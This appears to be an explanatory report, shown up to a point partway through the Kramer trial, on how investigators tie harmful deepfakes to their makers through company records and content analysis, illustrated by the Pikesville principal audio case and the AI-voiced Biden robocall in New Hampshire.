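# Tracing the Makers of Harmful Deepfakes: Account Records Compared with Content Analysis

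## What it takes to tie a fake to a person

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that depicts a real person. Harmful deepfakes include sexual images of people who never posed for them, and cloned voices of politicians or employers saying things they never said.

When a harmful deepfake turns up, investigators can look for the person responsible in two ways. They can follow records: the logins, internet addresses, payments and stored requests that online companies keep about their users, and that the law can compel those companies to hand over. Or they can analyse the file for traces of the software that produced it. The two routes overlap less than one might expect, because tying a fake to a person means proving several separate things:

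1. The file is fake.
2. A certain tool made it.
3. A certain account used that tool to make it.
4. A certain account published it.
5. A certain person was behind the account and acted knowingly.

Prosecutors do not need every link in every case. If the charge is publishing a fake nude, it may not matter which tool made the picture. One person can also make a fake and another publish it, in which case the third and fourth links lead to different people.

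### What the file can show

Content analysis helps mainly with the first two links. A detector is software that classifies a file as synthetic or not from the file alone, and its accuracy depends heavily on the file. Model attribution means working out from the file which AI model or company's tool made it. A watermark is a hidden signal that a tool adds to a file when generating it and that a matching decoder can read later. Provenance metadata is signed information about a file's origin that is attached to the file and can be stripped out.

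Content analysis normally identifies only the tool that made a fake. If a decoder finds a company's watermark in a picture, anyone with access to that company's model could have made the picture. A user-level watermark contains a message that points to the account that generated the file, but someone still has to look up the message in the company's records to find out which customer it belongs to.

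The other links need records from the start, and different companies usually hold those records. A generation service is an online service that makes synthetic media for its users and can log their requests. The information it holds about a user is the generation record. The site, phone carrier or messaging service that spread the file holds a separate publication record about whoever sent it.

Records can establish the early links too. If the generation service kept the request with the resulting picture, nobody needs a detector to prove that the picture is synthetic. The person in the picture can also testify that the scene never happened, or find the genuine photograph that the faker started from.

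Tracing a maker through records is hard when the fake was made with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. No company logs that use, so any evidence for the third link has to come from the maker's own devices.

### What companies hold

A company's file on a user typically starts with the email address, and perhaps the phone number, that the user gave at sign-up. The company then records the internet protocol (IP) address and time of each login, along with some details of the device. Paying customers also leave card or bank details. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, told US senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that its reports to the national clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material include names, email addresses and phone numbers where it has them, together with IP addresses and session data.

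A warrant to OpenAI can also yield content, including "text or files input or output" by the user, according to the company's description quoted in a post at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025). For a deepfake, that could mean the prompt, the photograph of the victim that the user uploaded, and the finished fake.

Account records vary in how well they establish identity. Users can enter any name they like unless the service runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, verifying customers' identities before serving them, as a bank does. A payment card is stronger evidence because a bank issued it, though it may be stolen. An IP address is stronger evidence than an unverified name but weaker than a card.

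### From an IP address to a household

An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection. Public registries list which internet provider controls each block of addresses, and the provider's records show which customer had a given address at a given moment. So investigators take an IP address and a time from a website's log, look up the provider, and subpoena it for the subscriber's name and street address.

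Investigators can trace an internet address to one customer only if the website's log is precise enough. Addresses of the older and still very common type are scarce, so internet providers and mobile networks put many customers behind each one, as Cloudflare's *One IP address, many users* (2025) describes. O'Reilly writes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet standards body, that hundreds or thousands of customers may share an address at once. To identify one of them, investigators also need the exact connection time and the source port, a number that distinguishes one connection from the others behind the same address. Many servers log only the address and the time, and without the port the provider may be unable to identify the customer.

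A virtual private network (VPN) relays a user's traffic so that websites see the VPN company's address instead of the user's. Tracing that address leads to the company, which may keep no logs.

Even a clean trace identifies only the person who pays for the internet connection, a problem courts have faced in copyright disputes. Project DISCO's *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement* recounts how a film's owner traced repeated downloads to one address in Portland, Oregon. The owner sent 400 notices there without an answer and then subpoenaed the provider, Comcast, whose records listed Thomas Gonzales as the subscriber. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to let the case against Gonzales go forward on that basis. The judges held, in a passage the ABA Journal quotes, that his status as subscriber "does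 not create a reasonable inference that he is also the infringer". They noted that family members and roommates may share a connection, and that a "frugal neighbor" may borrow an unsecured one.

That was a civil suit, and the question was whether a bare allegation was enough to proceed. Criminal investigators have more options, so an IP address is a good lead for them even though it is poor proof of who made the fake. They can use the subscriber's address to find the home, and a judge may then let them search the phones and computers inside.

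### What each kind of US legal process obtains

Legal process means the subpoenas, court orders, warrants and production orders that compel a company to hand over records. The main statute for US investigators is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Under its central section, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the government must meet stricter requirements to obtain more revealing information.

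| Step | What the government needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Only the request | The company keeps what it has for 90 days, and for 90 more if asked again. It hands over nothing. |
| Subpoena | An agency, grand jury or trial subpoena, normally with no judge's approval in advance | Name, address, session times, length and type of service, phone or other subscriber number, assigned IP addresses, card or bank account number |
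| Court order | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | The items above, plus other records that are not content, such as detailed activity logs |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, in the view of a judge | All of it, including content: messages, prompts, uploads and outputs |

The preservation request is often the most urgent of these. OpenAI (2026) warns in its policy for government requests that it may not retain records in the normal course of business without a preservation request. Anthropic states that such a request does not by itself oblige the company to disclose anything. Investigators use the 90 days to assemble the facts for a subpoena or a warrant.

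The warrant row simplifies the Stored Communications Act, whose text still lets the government obtain some content with less than a warrant. For example, it can obtain content that has been in storage for more than 180 days if it notifies the customer first. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes a single warrant rule for all content.

Practice has already moved most of the way toward requiring a warrant for content. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) describes a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails, so police need a warrant even where the Act would allow access without one. Microsoft and OpenAI both ask for a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant for content.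 SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" but does not say which it requires for a user's prompts.

Governments sent OpenAI 620 requests for non-content data and 146 for content from January to June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the previous six months, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests and 62 of 75 content requests. These totals cover every kind of investigation, and deepfakes are probably a small part of them.

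### Does the Act cover generation services?

Congress wrote the Act with email and remote data storage in mind, and it is not entirely clear whether it covers a company whose customers talk to a machine. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. She points out that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for more than twenty years, even though there is only a computer at the other end. Courts have also counted the search terms people type as contents. By that reasoning, prompts and the images they produce are contents too, so police need a warrant to get them. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (Perkins Coie, 2026) reports that a panel of practitioners mostly agreed, but conceded that the Act's dated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

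On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covers ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). I would not put much weight on this for police work, because OpenAI was trying to keep chat logs sealed in civil lawsuits, it had the burden of persuasion, and nobody was asking what the police would have needed to get the logs.

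If other courts hold that the Act doesn't cover generation services, the protection for prompts would rest on company policy and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Under an old rule, people generally lose that constitutional protection for information they hand to a third party such as a bank. The Supreme Court has narrowed the rule for location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, which the government had obtained with a court order short of a warrant. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it held that police also conduct a search when they get location history from a company. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the justices left the lower court to decide whether the warrant in that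 case was reasonable. Nobody knows yet whether prompts will get the same treatment. As of May 2026, before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) had found no federal court that had decided the question for chatbot histories.

For now, investigators who want prompts are better off getting a warrant. A warrant satisfies the strictest reading of the Act, and evidence is much harder to exclude from a trial when a judge approved the search.

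An earlier, more practical obstacle is identifying the account. OpenAI's policy requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and SpaceXSI's has a similar condition. Investigators who have only a picture usually have to find the account through the publication record, so they often establish the fourth link before the third.

### One image, from the file to the person

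Suppose a picture appears on a town's online forum. It shows a school nurse slumped beside an open medicine cabinet, and she says it never happened. (The case is invented.)

A detector rates the picture as probably synthetic. The nurse then finds stronger evidence on the school's website, where her own staff portrait shows the same face at the same angle. This establishes the first link, that the picture is fake. The picture also contains the watermark of a commercial generation service, which establishes the second link, the service that made it, but does not identify a user.

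Police send preservation requests to the forum and the generation service that afternoon. A subpoena to the forum produces records for the fourth link, the publishing account: a throwaway email address and an IP address, with the port and time of the post. The IP address belongs to a local internet provider, and a second subpoena identifies the subscriber, a woman who lives with her husband and two adult sons.

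Police then ask the generation service whether any account used the same IP address that evening. One did, and the payment card on it is in the younger son's name. Because police can now name an account, a judge issues a warrant for its contents. The service hands over the records that establish the third link: the portrait of the nurse that the user had uploaded, a prompt asking for the woman in the photo passed out by a medicine cabinet, and an output identical to the forum picture.

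The son says his brother borrows his laptop. The prompt proves that whoever typed it knew the scene was invented, but not who typed it. So police get another warrant, for the son's phone. The phone is still logged in to the forum account and holds a message he sent to a friend an hour before the post, saying he was about to get the nurse fired.

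## The fake recording of a Maryland school principal

In January 2024, a fake audio clip spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to insult Black students, Black teachers and Jewish parents. Police traced the clip to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, and in 2025 a judge sent him to jail for it. The investigation was messier than the one in the invented case of the nurse. Detectives had a suspect's name on the first day, and Eiswert's union says it had an expert analysis within two days, but officials didn't publicly clear Eiswert for fourteen weeks.

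### How the clip spread

Eiswert and Darien had been at odds for months. In December 2023 Eiswert was investigating a $1,916 payment that Darien had put through the school payroll for an assistant girls' soccer coach. The money went to Darien's roommate, who coached basketball at the school and, according to police, had never helped with soccer. Eiswert had also reprimanded Darien for firing a coach without approval. Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI to make his boss* (2024), citing the arrest warrant, reports that Eiswert had told Darien the school might not renew his contract.

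Around 10 p.m. on 16 January, a Gmail user called TJFOUST9 emailed an MP3 file to three members of staff under the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording". Price (2024), who covered the charging document for the Baltimore Sun, identifies the recipients as two physical education teachers and Darien himself. The voice in the recording said the school should never have hired one of those teachers. That teacher told police that she sent the file to a student who she knew would spread it quickly, and she also sent it to news outlets and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The recording was on social media about half an hour after the email, and an Instagram account with 261,000 followers that covers crime in Baltimore also posted it.

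The school district removed Eiswert at once. Callers overwhelmed the front desk, and he received threats, including one from a person who told him the world would be better if he were buried. Teachers who thought the clip was a secret recording began to worry about hidden microphones, and one made sensitive phone calls from a car in the parking lot. The voice addressed someone called Kathy, and the public soon decided this was Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal. She told police that the conversation never took place.

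### From a Gmail account to the athletic director

Detectives interviewed Eiswert on 17 January. He said the voice was not his, and that he suspected AI and thought Darien was responsible. The first lead therefore came from the victim, who knew who had a grudge against him, rather than from records or analysis of the file.

The records supported his claim. In response to a subpoena, Google provided the IP address used to create the TJFOUST9 account and its recovery phone number, which lets a user back in after losing a password. According to Lake's CNN report *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language*, which is based on the sworn police statement, the address led to a relative of Darien and the phone number to Darien himself. Price identifies the relative as his grandmother and adds that detectives also subpoenaed the phone companies AT&T and T-Mobile, and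 that following the paper trail took two months.

The phone number was much stronger evidence than the IP address, which pointed only to a household. The person who sets up an account normally chooses its recovery number, and the number has to work to be useful. Whoever invented "TJ Foust" had attached Darien's own number to the account.

Darien told detectives that he did not know a TJ Foust and had no part in making or releasing the clip. He admitted to "having issues" with Eiswert and to sending the recording from his work email to someone he shouldn't have, according to WMAR's *Disgruntled ex athletic director allegedly created AI racist rant*. One of the teachers gave police another reason to doubt him when she said that Darien and the other teacher had phoned to tell her to check her email.

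Police also had the school network's logs. A district IT employee found that Darien had used the network to reach OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on 18 December, 19 December and 15 January, the day before the email. The logs were weak evidence about the recording. The charging documents, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, describe these tools as programs that take typed text and "produce conversational results". A chatbot could have drafted the principal's lines, but cloning his voice took other software, and the log entries that police described did not include any.

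When police arrested Darien on 25 April, they could show that he was behind the account that sent the clip, but not yet how he had made it. That evidence was on his phone, which they had a warrant to search but could not unlock for nine months. *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that prosecutors told the court Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", opened an account on a voice-generation website and bought a subscription. He had then uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023. Investigators also found that he had uploaded audio files to his Gmail account, one of them called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3".

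The voice-cloning website presumably had much of this information from the start, but police had to know which website to ask. Many companies sell voice cloning, and no expert had worked out from the sound which one was used.

### What the audio experts concluded

Eiswert's union was the first to question the clip. The union's director, Billy Burke, noticed that it seemed to be a conversation but had no second voice or school background noise. The union says it gave the district a forensic analysis within 48 hours of the clip's release, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*. According to Eiswert's later lawsuit, quoted by the education news site K-12 Dive, the union's experts concluded that someone had compiled the recording "in a fraudulent and deceptive manner", but said only that it was "possibly" fabricated entirely with AI.

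In March, before any arrest, The Baltimore Banner asked two more parties to analyze the clip. Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics lab at the University at Buffalo, ran it through five detectors. Four rated it AI-generated with 99% certainty, and the fifth, which Lyu considers less reliable, gave 74%. Lyu also noticed signs of editing and guessed that someone had used an online voice generator. Reality Defender, a company that sells detection software, agreed that the voice was almost certainly synthetic and said someone had probably played the clip through a speaker and re-recorded it on another device to disguise its origin. Neither claimed complete certainty, and Lyu warned that a court might not accept such analysis without other evidence.

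The findings of the police's own experts became public when Darien was arrested, after the subpoenas had already identified him. According to the charging documents, Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver found "traces of AI-generated content" and thought that a person had then added background noise for realism. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had spliced several recordings together with unknown software. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, the experts' overall conclusion was that the recording was "suspicious and unlikely to be authentic". The police chief was much more certain, telling reporters that he had "conclusive evidence" that the recording was not authentic and that AI had generated it.

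Grigoras was less sure that AI was involved than the police had suggested. He testified in January 2025 at a Daubert hearing, where a judge decides whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the evidence. In *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*, a lawyer's account of the hearing, Berman quotes Grigoras's report as finding "no traces of synthesized voice left by AI tools". Grigoras explained that the added noise could cover the small details that would reveal AI or the method of editing. He would say only that the clip came either from AI followed by human editing or from human editing alone.

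Grigoras was much more certain that the clip was not a recording of a man talking. The voice went on for 44 seconds without a breath, whereas an adult breathes every three to five seconds. The signal had six major discontinuities, and the background noise differed on either side of a break. One word was cut short. He thought that assembling such a speech by hand would have taken a vast amount of source material and a lot of time, so AI was the more likely explanation, though he did not claim to have proved it.

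His report is hard to reconcile with the charging documents. Police may have turned his observation that AI recordings contain similar breaks into a finding that this recording contained traces of AI. Prosecutors repeated the stronger claim when they read the facts into the record at the plea hearing, three months after his testimony.

Grigoras also never had the original file. He recommended that investigators obtain it, but they did not, so he worked from one or two links to a website where someone had posted the clip. Uploading often compresses audio and destroys fine detail. The MP3 emailed to three school inboxes on 16 January would presumably have been a better copy.

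Evidence from the phone later showed that Darien had uploaded Eiswert's voice to a cloning website, so Lyu's detectors and his guess about an online generator had been right. Both could have been wrong about another file, and in March 2024 nobody had that evidence to check them against.

### Charges, plea and sentence

Lawyers at first doubted that anyone could be prosecuted. In March 2024 Melba Pearson, a vice chair of the American Bar Association's criminal justice section, told the Banner that she could not think of a charge that would apply to whoever had faked the clip.

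Baltimore County prosecutors charged Darien with disturbing school operations, an old offence, as well as stalking, retaliating against a witness, and theft over the soccer payment. The state's attorney, Scott Shellenberger, said this was his office's first case involving AI. He complained that the school charge carried a maximum sentence of only six months and said legislators should update the law.

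The old offence's one advantage was that prosecutors did not have to prove AI was involved. At the Daubert hearing, the defence argued that the state did not know whether software or a human editor had produced the clip. The judge replied that this was a question for the jury and did not really matter, and he admitted Grigoras's report.

The case never went to a jury because on 28 April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, meaning he accepted that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but did not admit guilt. In return, prosecutors dropped the other charges. They asked for a six-month sentence, and the judge gave him four months, partly because he had apologised, according to the television station KVIA. Darien had told the court that he was taking responsibility "for my part" and had never meant to harm anyone.

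By then he was in custody on far more serious charges, unrelated to the recording. The Baltimore Banner reported that the FBI arrested him on 27 January 2025, the day before his state trial was due to begin, after investigators searching his online accounts found sexual images of teenage boys. He later pleaded guilty to sexually exploiting a child. A federal judge sentenced him to two decades in prison, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

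### Could either route have supported a charge alone?

Analysis of the sound could not have produced a defendant, since at best it would have identified the software.

The records available in April 2024 showed that Darien had used a false name to send out a recording of his boss, but not that the recording was fake. Had it been genuine, he would have looked like a whistleblower with a grudge. To prove a crime, prosecutors had to show that the clip was fake and that Darien knew it. Eiswert and Albert both denied that the conversation had happened. Their word might have been enough for an arrest, but both had strong reasons to deny it, and a jury might have wanted more evidence. The experts independently supported their denials, and Darien's use of an alias, which he then lied about, suggested that he knew the recording was fake.

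The phone's records of a search for voice cloning, a paid account and an uploaded sample of the victim's voice would have shown that the clip was fake, that Darien made it on purpose, and how he did it. If detectives had opened the phone in April, they would hardly have needed an audio expert to convict him. They still had reason to hire one, because they could not know what was on the phone or whether they would ever get into it.

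### What the wait cost

Convicting Darien required proof of who he was and what he had done, but the district could clear Eiswert with much less. The clip was the only evidence against Eiswert, so the district needed only good reason to think it was not a true recording. It did not need to know who had made the clip, or whether it was made with AI or an audio editor.

A spliced recording can still contain real words, since someone could edit a genuine rant to make it sound worse. The six breaks alone would therefore not have cleared Eiswert. The 44 seconds without a breath helped him more because they counted against the idea that he had said these things and someone had merely trimmed them.

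If the union's account is right, the district had an expert opinion that the clip was fraudulent by about 19 January. It had some grounds for caution, because the opinion came from the union that represented Eiswert, and the union's experts hedged on whether AI was used. When a reporter asked the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, why it had taken three months to vindicate him, she said that the district "couldn't attest to the veracity of the recording" and had asked people not to rush to judgment. But the district could have commissioned its own analysis, or announced that experts had found signs of fabrication. Rogers had publicly called the comments "disturbing" in January, and for the next three months the district did not tell the public whether Eiswert had made them.

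Eiswert spent that time on leave, with police guarding his house. In his lawsuit against the district and Darien, summarised in Law&Crime's *'Refused to correct the record'*, he said that the district cut him off from his email and colleagues, and that he had passed a polygraph test about the clip. After the arrest, the district kept its temporary administrators at Pikesville for the rest of the year, and in July 2024 it made Eiswert principal of a middle school. The parties settled the lawsuit in October 2025 on undisclosed terms. At the sentencing, the judge said that a "good section of the community" would always see Eiswert differently, "whether it's deserved or not".

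Albert's name had come up only in passing in the clip. In June 2026 she sued Darien and the district. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the lawsuit, she had moved to a job supervising online learning, started seeing a therapist and put security cameras around her home. She says the top search results for her name are still about the recording.

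## The New Hampshire robocall in President Biden's voice

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a recorded phone message in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. Voting in a primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in November.

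Investigators in New Hampshire had no suspect, unlike in the Pikesville case, where the victim named one on the first day, so they had to start from the call itself. Phone company records led them to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had ordered the calls. Analysis of the audio pointed to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, which found the account used to make the recording. That account belonged to a street magician whom Kramer had paid. Kramer admitted ordering the calls, but a jury acquitted him.

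### A false caller ID

The calls appeared to come from New Hampshire's Democratic establishment. The message ended by telling listeners which number to ring to stop the calls, and the same number appeared on their caller ID. It belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair (Newsday, *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*). She was treasurer of a group asking Democrats to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot.

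Sullivan had nothing to do with the robocalls. Strangers began phoning her at about 6:17 p.m., and on Monday morning she reported the robocalls to the state attorney general. The White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake.

Kramer had found her number in a federal campaign finance filing. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state, and that using her number was "a deliberate move by me". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, quotes the interview in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the main public account of the investigation.

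### Following the call back through the phone companies

Supplying a false caller ID number, known as spoofing, changes what the recipient sees but not the records of the companies that carried the call. A call often crosses several networks, and each company logs where it received the call from.

Traceback uses those logs in reverse. In the United States the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium run by the trade association USTelecom, does the work:

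1. The group starts with a reported call and asks the recipient's phone company which carrier delivered it.
2. That carrier checks its logs for the call and names the carrier before it. The group keeps asking until it reaches the originating provider, the company that put the call onto the phone network for a customer.
3. The originating provider names its customer.
4. If the customer was calling on someone else's behalf, investigators ask that customer for its client, with a subpoena if necessary.

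The group identified Lingo Telecom, a Michigan company, as the originating provider for some of the calls. Lingo said it had received them from Life Corporation, a telemarketing company in Texas. Life told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting, a related company that sells recorded-message campaigns, had used its equipment to place 9,581 calls. Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client.

Life's answer to the FCC's subpoena is dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls. The FCC's file also includes Kramer's emails to Voice Broadcasting. On the Friday before the primary, he asked for a Sunday night robocall to "probably 25k" numbers. On Saturday he sent a list of voters, the recording and the calling hours, and on Sunday he told the company which caller ID number to use. A subpoena was enough to get these emails because they were the companies' own business correspondence, not messages stored for a customer.

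The publication record in this case contained the client's name, his instructions and the recording itself. That was far better than the record in the Pikesville case, where Google gave detectives a recovery phone number and an IP address. It also helped that every company in the chain was a US business that knew who its customer was.

Kramer had not expected the call to be traced. The magician said in a sworn statement that Kramer told him it was untraceable because it was spoofed.

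### The magician goes public

On 6 February state and federal officials publicly named Lingo and Life, but not Kramer. The public learned about him on 23 February from NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). The magician, Paul Carpenter, said Kramer had hired him to make the recording. He showed reporters text messages, call logs and two Venmo payments totalling $150 from an account in the name of Kramer's father. The audio had cost Carpenter $1 and taken him less than 20 minutes to make.

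Carpenter said he had not known how Kramer would use the recording and had assumed that the campaigns approved of the voice projects. Kramer had earlier paid him to imitate Senator Lindsey Graham for what seemed to be polling calls. When NBC first reported on the Biden calls, Kramer texted Carpenter a link to the story with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter said he then deleted their emails because Kramer asked him to. The FCC subpoenaed both men and still got the emails from Kramer.

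Kramer had also worked for Dean Phillips, a Democrat who was running against Biden. Phillips's campaign had paid him nearly $260,000, which it said was for getting Phillips onto ballots in other states. The campaign denied any part in the calls, NBC found no evidence that it had directed them, and Kramer said the idea was his own.

Three days after the NBC story, Kramer told the Associated Press that he was behind the calls and had wanted to send a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI (Ramer, 2024).

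Investigators could already tie Kramer to the calls through Life's records, but those records did not show who had made the audio. Carpenter provided that information. In terms of the five links, the account that made the fake and the account that published it belonged to different people.

### Working out which tool made the voice

While the carriers checked their logs, journalists and security companies tried to identify the software. The attorney general's office sent Bloomberg a copy of the recording on 22 January. ElevenLabs' own classifier, designed to recognise speech from its system, gave a 2% chance that the clip was synthetic or made with ElevenLabs. According to Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*, other detection tools rated it a deepfake but could not identify the software used to make it.

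The only copies available were recordings of a phone call. Phone lines discard much of the sound, and a moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum said that the classifier could recognise the company's audio only from the raw file.

Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting voice fraud, got further. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024), by the company's chief executive, describes the method. Pindrop's software removed silence, noise and music from the 39-second clip and converted the rest to phone quality. It then cut the audio into 155 quarter-second pieces and scored each for signs of a live speaker. After the first two seconds, every piece scored low enough to count as synthetic.

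To identify the tool, Pindrop's software turned the traces in the voice into a list of numbers that the company calls a "fakeprint". The company compared it with data from 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems and found a 99% likelihood that the clip came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components".

That 99% is the output of Pindrop's own software. Balasubramaniyan does not say how often the software names the wrong system, and it probably could not have named one that was missing from the company's collection. Pindrop also checked its answer with ElevenLabs' classifier, which gave 84% for Pindrop's cleaned-up copy of the audio but had given 2% for the uncleaned recording. The preparation of a phone recording can therefore decide the result. Siwei Lyu, who tested the Pikesville clip two months later, also ran a copy of the robocall through the classifier and concluded that ElevenLabs'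 software had probably made it.

Pindrop published its attribution on 25 January, four days after the calls, and Carpenter's account later confirmed it. The attribution was a useful lead at the time, and the Pikesville detectives had no such lead from the audio in their case. One correct result is little evidence of how often model attribution works, which has to be measured in controlled tests.

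Murphy and colleagues report, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings, traced the audio to the user who had created it and suspended the account. Only a generation service can take these steps. ElevenLabs would not comment on the case. Carpenter showed NBC a message saying that the company had closed his account, which was linked to his main email address, "due to unusual activity".

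The company has not explained how it found the account. It may have searched its stored audio or text for the script, which would have been easy because news outlets had already printed the message. Customers had to pay by credit card to clone voices, so the company's records may well have included Carpenter's card as well as his email address.

By 26 January, 12 days before Life's answer to the FCC, ElevenLabs could probably have identified the maker of the recording. Whether it told New Hampshire's investigators is not public. The FCC's order relies on Pindrop's post and NBC's story to show that Carpenter used ElevenLabs, and cites no records from the company. Those records would have led investigators only to Carpenter, and they would have needed his help or his messages to identify Kramer.

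### What the phone company vouched for

US phone companies are supposed to make spoofing harder. Since June 2021 most of them have had to sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The originating provider attaches a digitally signed statement to each call about how far it can vouch for the number shown. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the statement, along with other information, in deciding whether to block the call or mark it as suspicious. There are three levels of statement, known as attestations:

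| Level | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls arriving from abroad |

Lingo gave an A rating to all 3,978 of the calls it originated, though neither Life nor Kramer had any right to use Sullivan's number. Lingo changed its explanation, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). In February 2024 it said that a switch had applied the rating "inadvertently". In March it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had certified that it would identify its customers and had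 a verified link to the numbers they used. Lingo had relied on this form for every call from Life since.

The FCC decided that a phone company could not meet its duty with a blanket form that left all the checking to the customer. A false A-level attestation made other phone companies less likely to block the calls or warn people about them. The calls could still be traced, because the signature also identifies the company that signed them.

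In November 2023, a group of state attorneys general had warned Lingo in a letter about suspicious calls on its network. According to the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force's *Notice Letter* (2023), Lingo had given an A-level attestation to about 34% of the calls the task force examined.

A separate FCC rule requires originating providers to take "affirmative, effective measures" against illegal calls, including knowing their customers, but lets them choose their own methods. The FCC blamed Lingo's wrong attestations on poor know-your-customer (KYC) practices, but charged the company with violating the signing rule, not the KYC rule. It proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that its staff had verified.

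The FCC also argued that proper checks would probably have exposed the hoax and prevented the harm, but that depends on the check. Lingo already knew who Life was, so confirming its identity again would not have stopped anything. Accurately rating the calls B would have reduced trust in them without necessarily blocking them. The check that could have worked was asking Life for evidence that it was allowed to use this number.

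In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company may now give a call an A-level attestation only when it assigned the number to the caller itself, and it must confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records. The FCC has since proposed stricter checks for the whole industry in its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Originating providers would collect a name, physical address, government-issued identification number and second phone number before giving a customer service. They would also ask high-volume callers for the purpose of their calls and the IP address the calls will come from. The proposed base penalty is $2,500 per call, according to a summary on Mondaq.

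Most of these people would never make an illegal call, and the FCC asked for comments on the privacy risks of collecting so much information about them. Generation services face the same trade-off in deciding whether to check their users' identities.

### The fine against Kramer

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for violating the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly causing misleading caller ID information to appear with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC doubled the base penalty of $1,000 per call because it considered the conduct intentional, egregious and harmful. It then applied the $2,000 penalty to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, out of the 9,581.

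The violation was the false caller ID number, so the FCC did not need to prove who had made the audio, or even that AI was involved. It still had to show intent, and for that it relied on the script, Kramer's statements and his choice of Sullivan's number. He never contested the case. When the FCC proposed the fine in May, he confirmed by email that he had received the notice but did not respond to it.

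New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel said, "We will find you and you will pay," when she announced the fine.

### Why the jury acquitted him

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. The trial took place in Belknap County in June 2025. Nobody disputed that he had written the script, paid for the voice and ordered the calls.

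At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the primary calendar, but the state voted early anyway. Kramer argued that this made the primary a meaningless straw poll, so the voter suppression law did not apply. His lawyers also said that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary.

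Prosecutors tried to keep the straw poll argument out of the trial. According to the Associated Press article *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025), Judge Elizabeth Leonard allowed it because Kramer's understanding of the party's actions was relevant to his intent. She agreed to tell jurors that the state had held a primary as the law defined it, but they did not have to accept this.

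Kramer testified that the call was meant as a warning about AI and would be "my one good deed this year". Some of the records cast doubt on this, since he told Carpenter to keep quiet, asked him to delete their emails and said nothing publicly for a month. But he also told investigators that he picked Sullivan's number because he knew she would "blow it up", which fits a plan to attract attention. Sullivan testified that he phoned her months later to explain his motive and that she did not believe him.

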